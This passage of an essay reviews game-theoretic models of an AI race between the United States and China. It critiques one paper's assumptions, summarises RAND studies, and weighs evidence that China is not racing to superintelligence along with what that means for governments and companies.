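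The paper argues that governments are coming to expect more harm from losing control of AI, and cites expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but not that any government would accept losing the race to avoid the danger. The model also assumes that a pause makes AI completely safe and that competition ends once one country has superintelligence. If the loser could still build its own later, a careful winner would have prevented only the danger from the first one.

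RAND researchers have studied related games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, account for the returns from AI before AGI arrives and each side's beliefs about costs and dates. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that including risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, in the model could create conditions for cooperation.

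None of these models can show whether a rival is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, found that the Chinese Communist Party seemed mostly interested in particular uses of AI and had taken no clear position on building AI that could dominate the world. He also pointed out that a race can leave both countries worse off even if one ends up stronger than the other.

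China's intentions could change, and outsiders might not learn of a secret programme in time. But an American government that raced because it assumed China was racing could give China a reason to race that it had lacked. Companies are in a different position because their rivals are already competing openly. The questions for them are mainly how much of a lead they are willing to give up for safety, and whether anyone can make their competitors give up as much.
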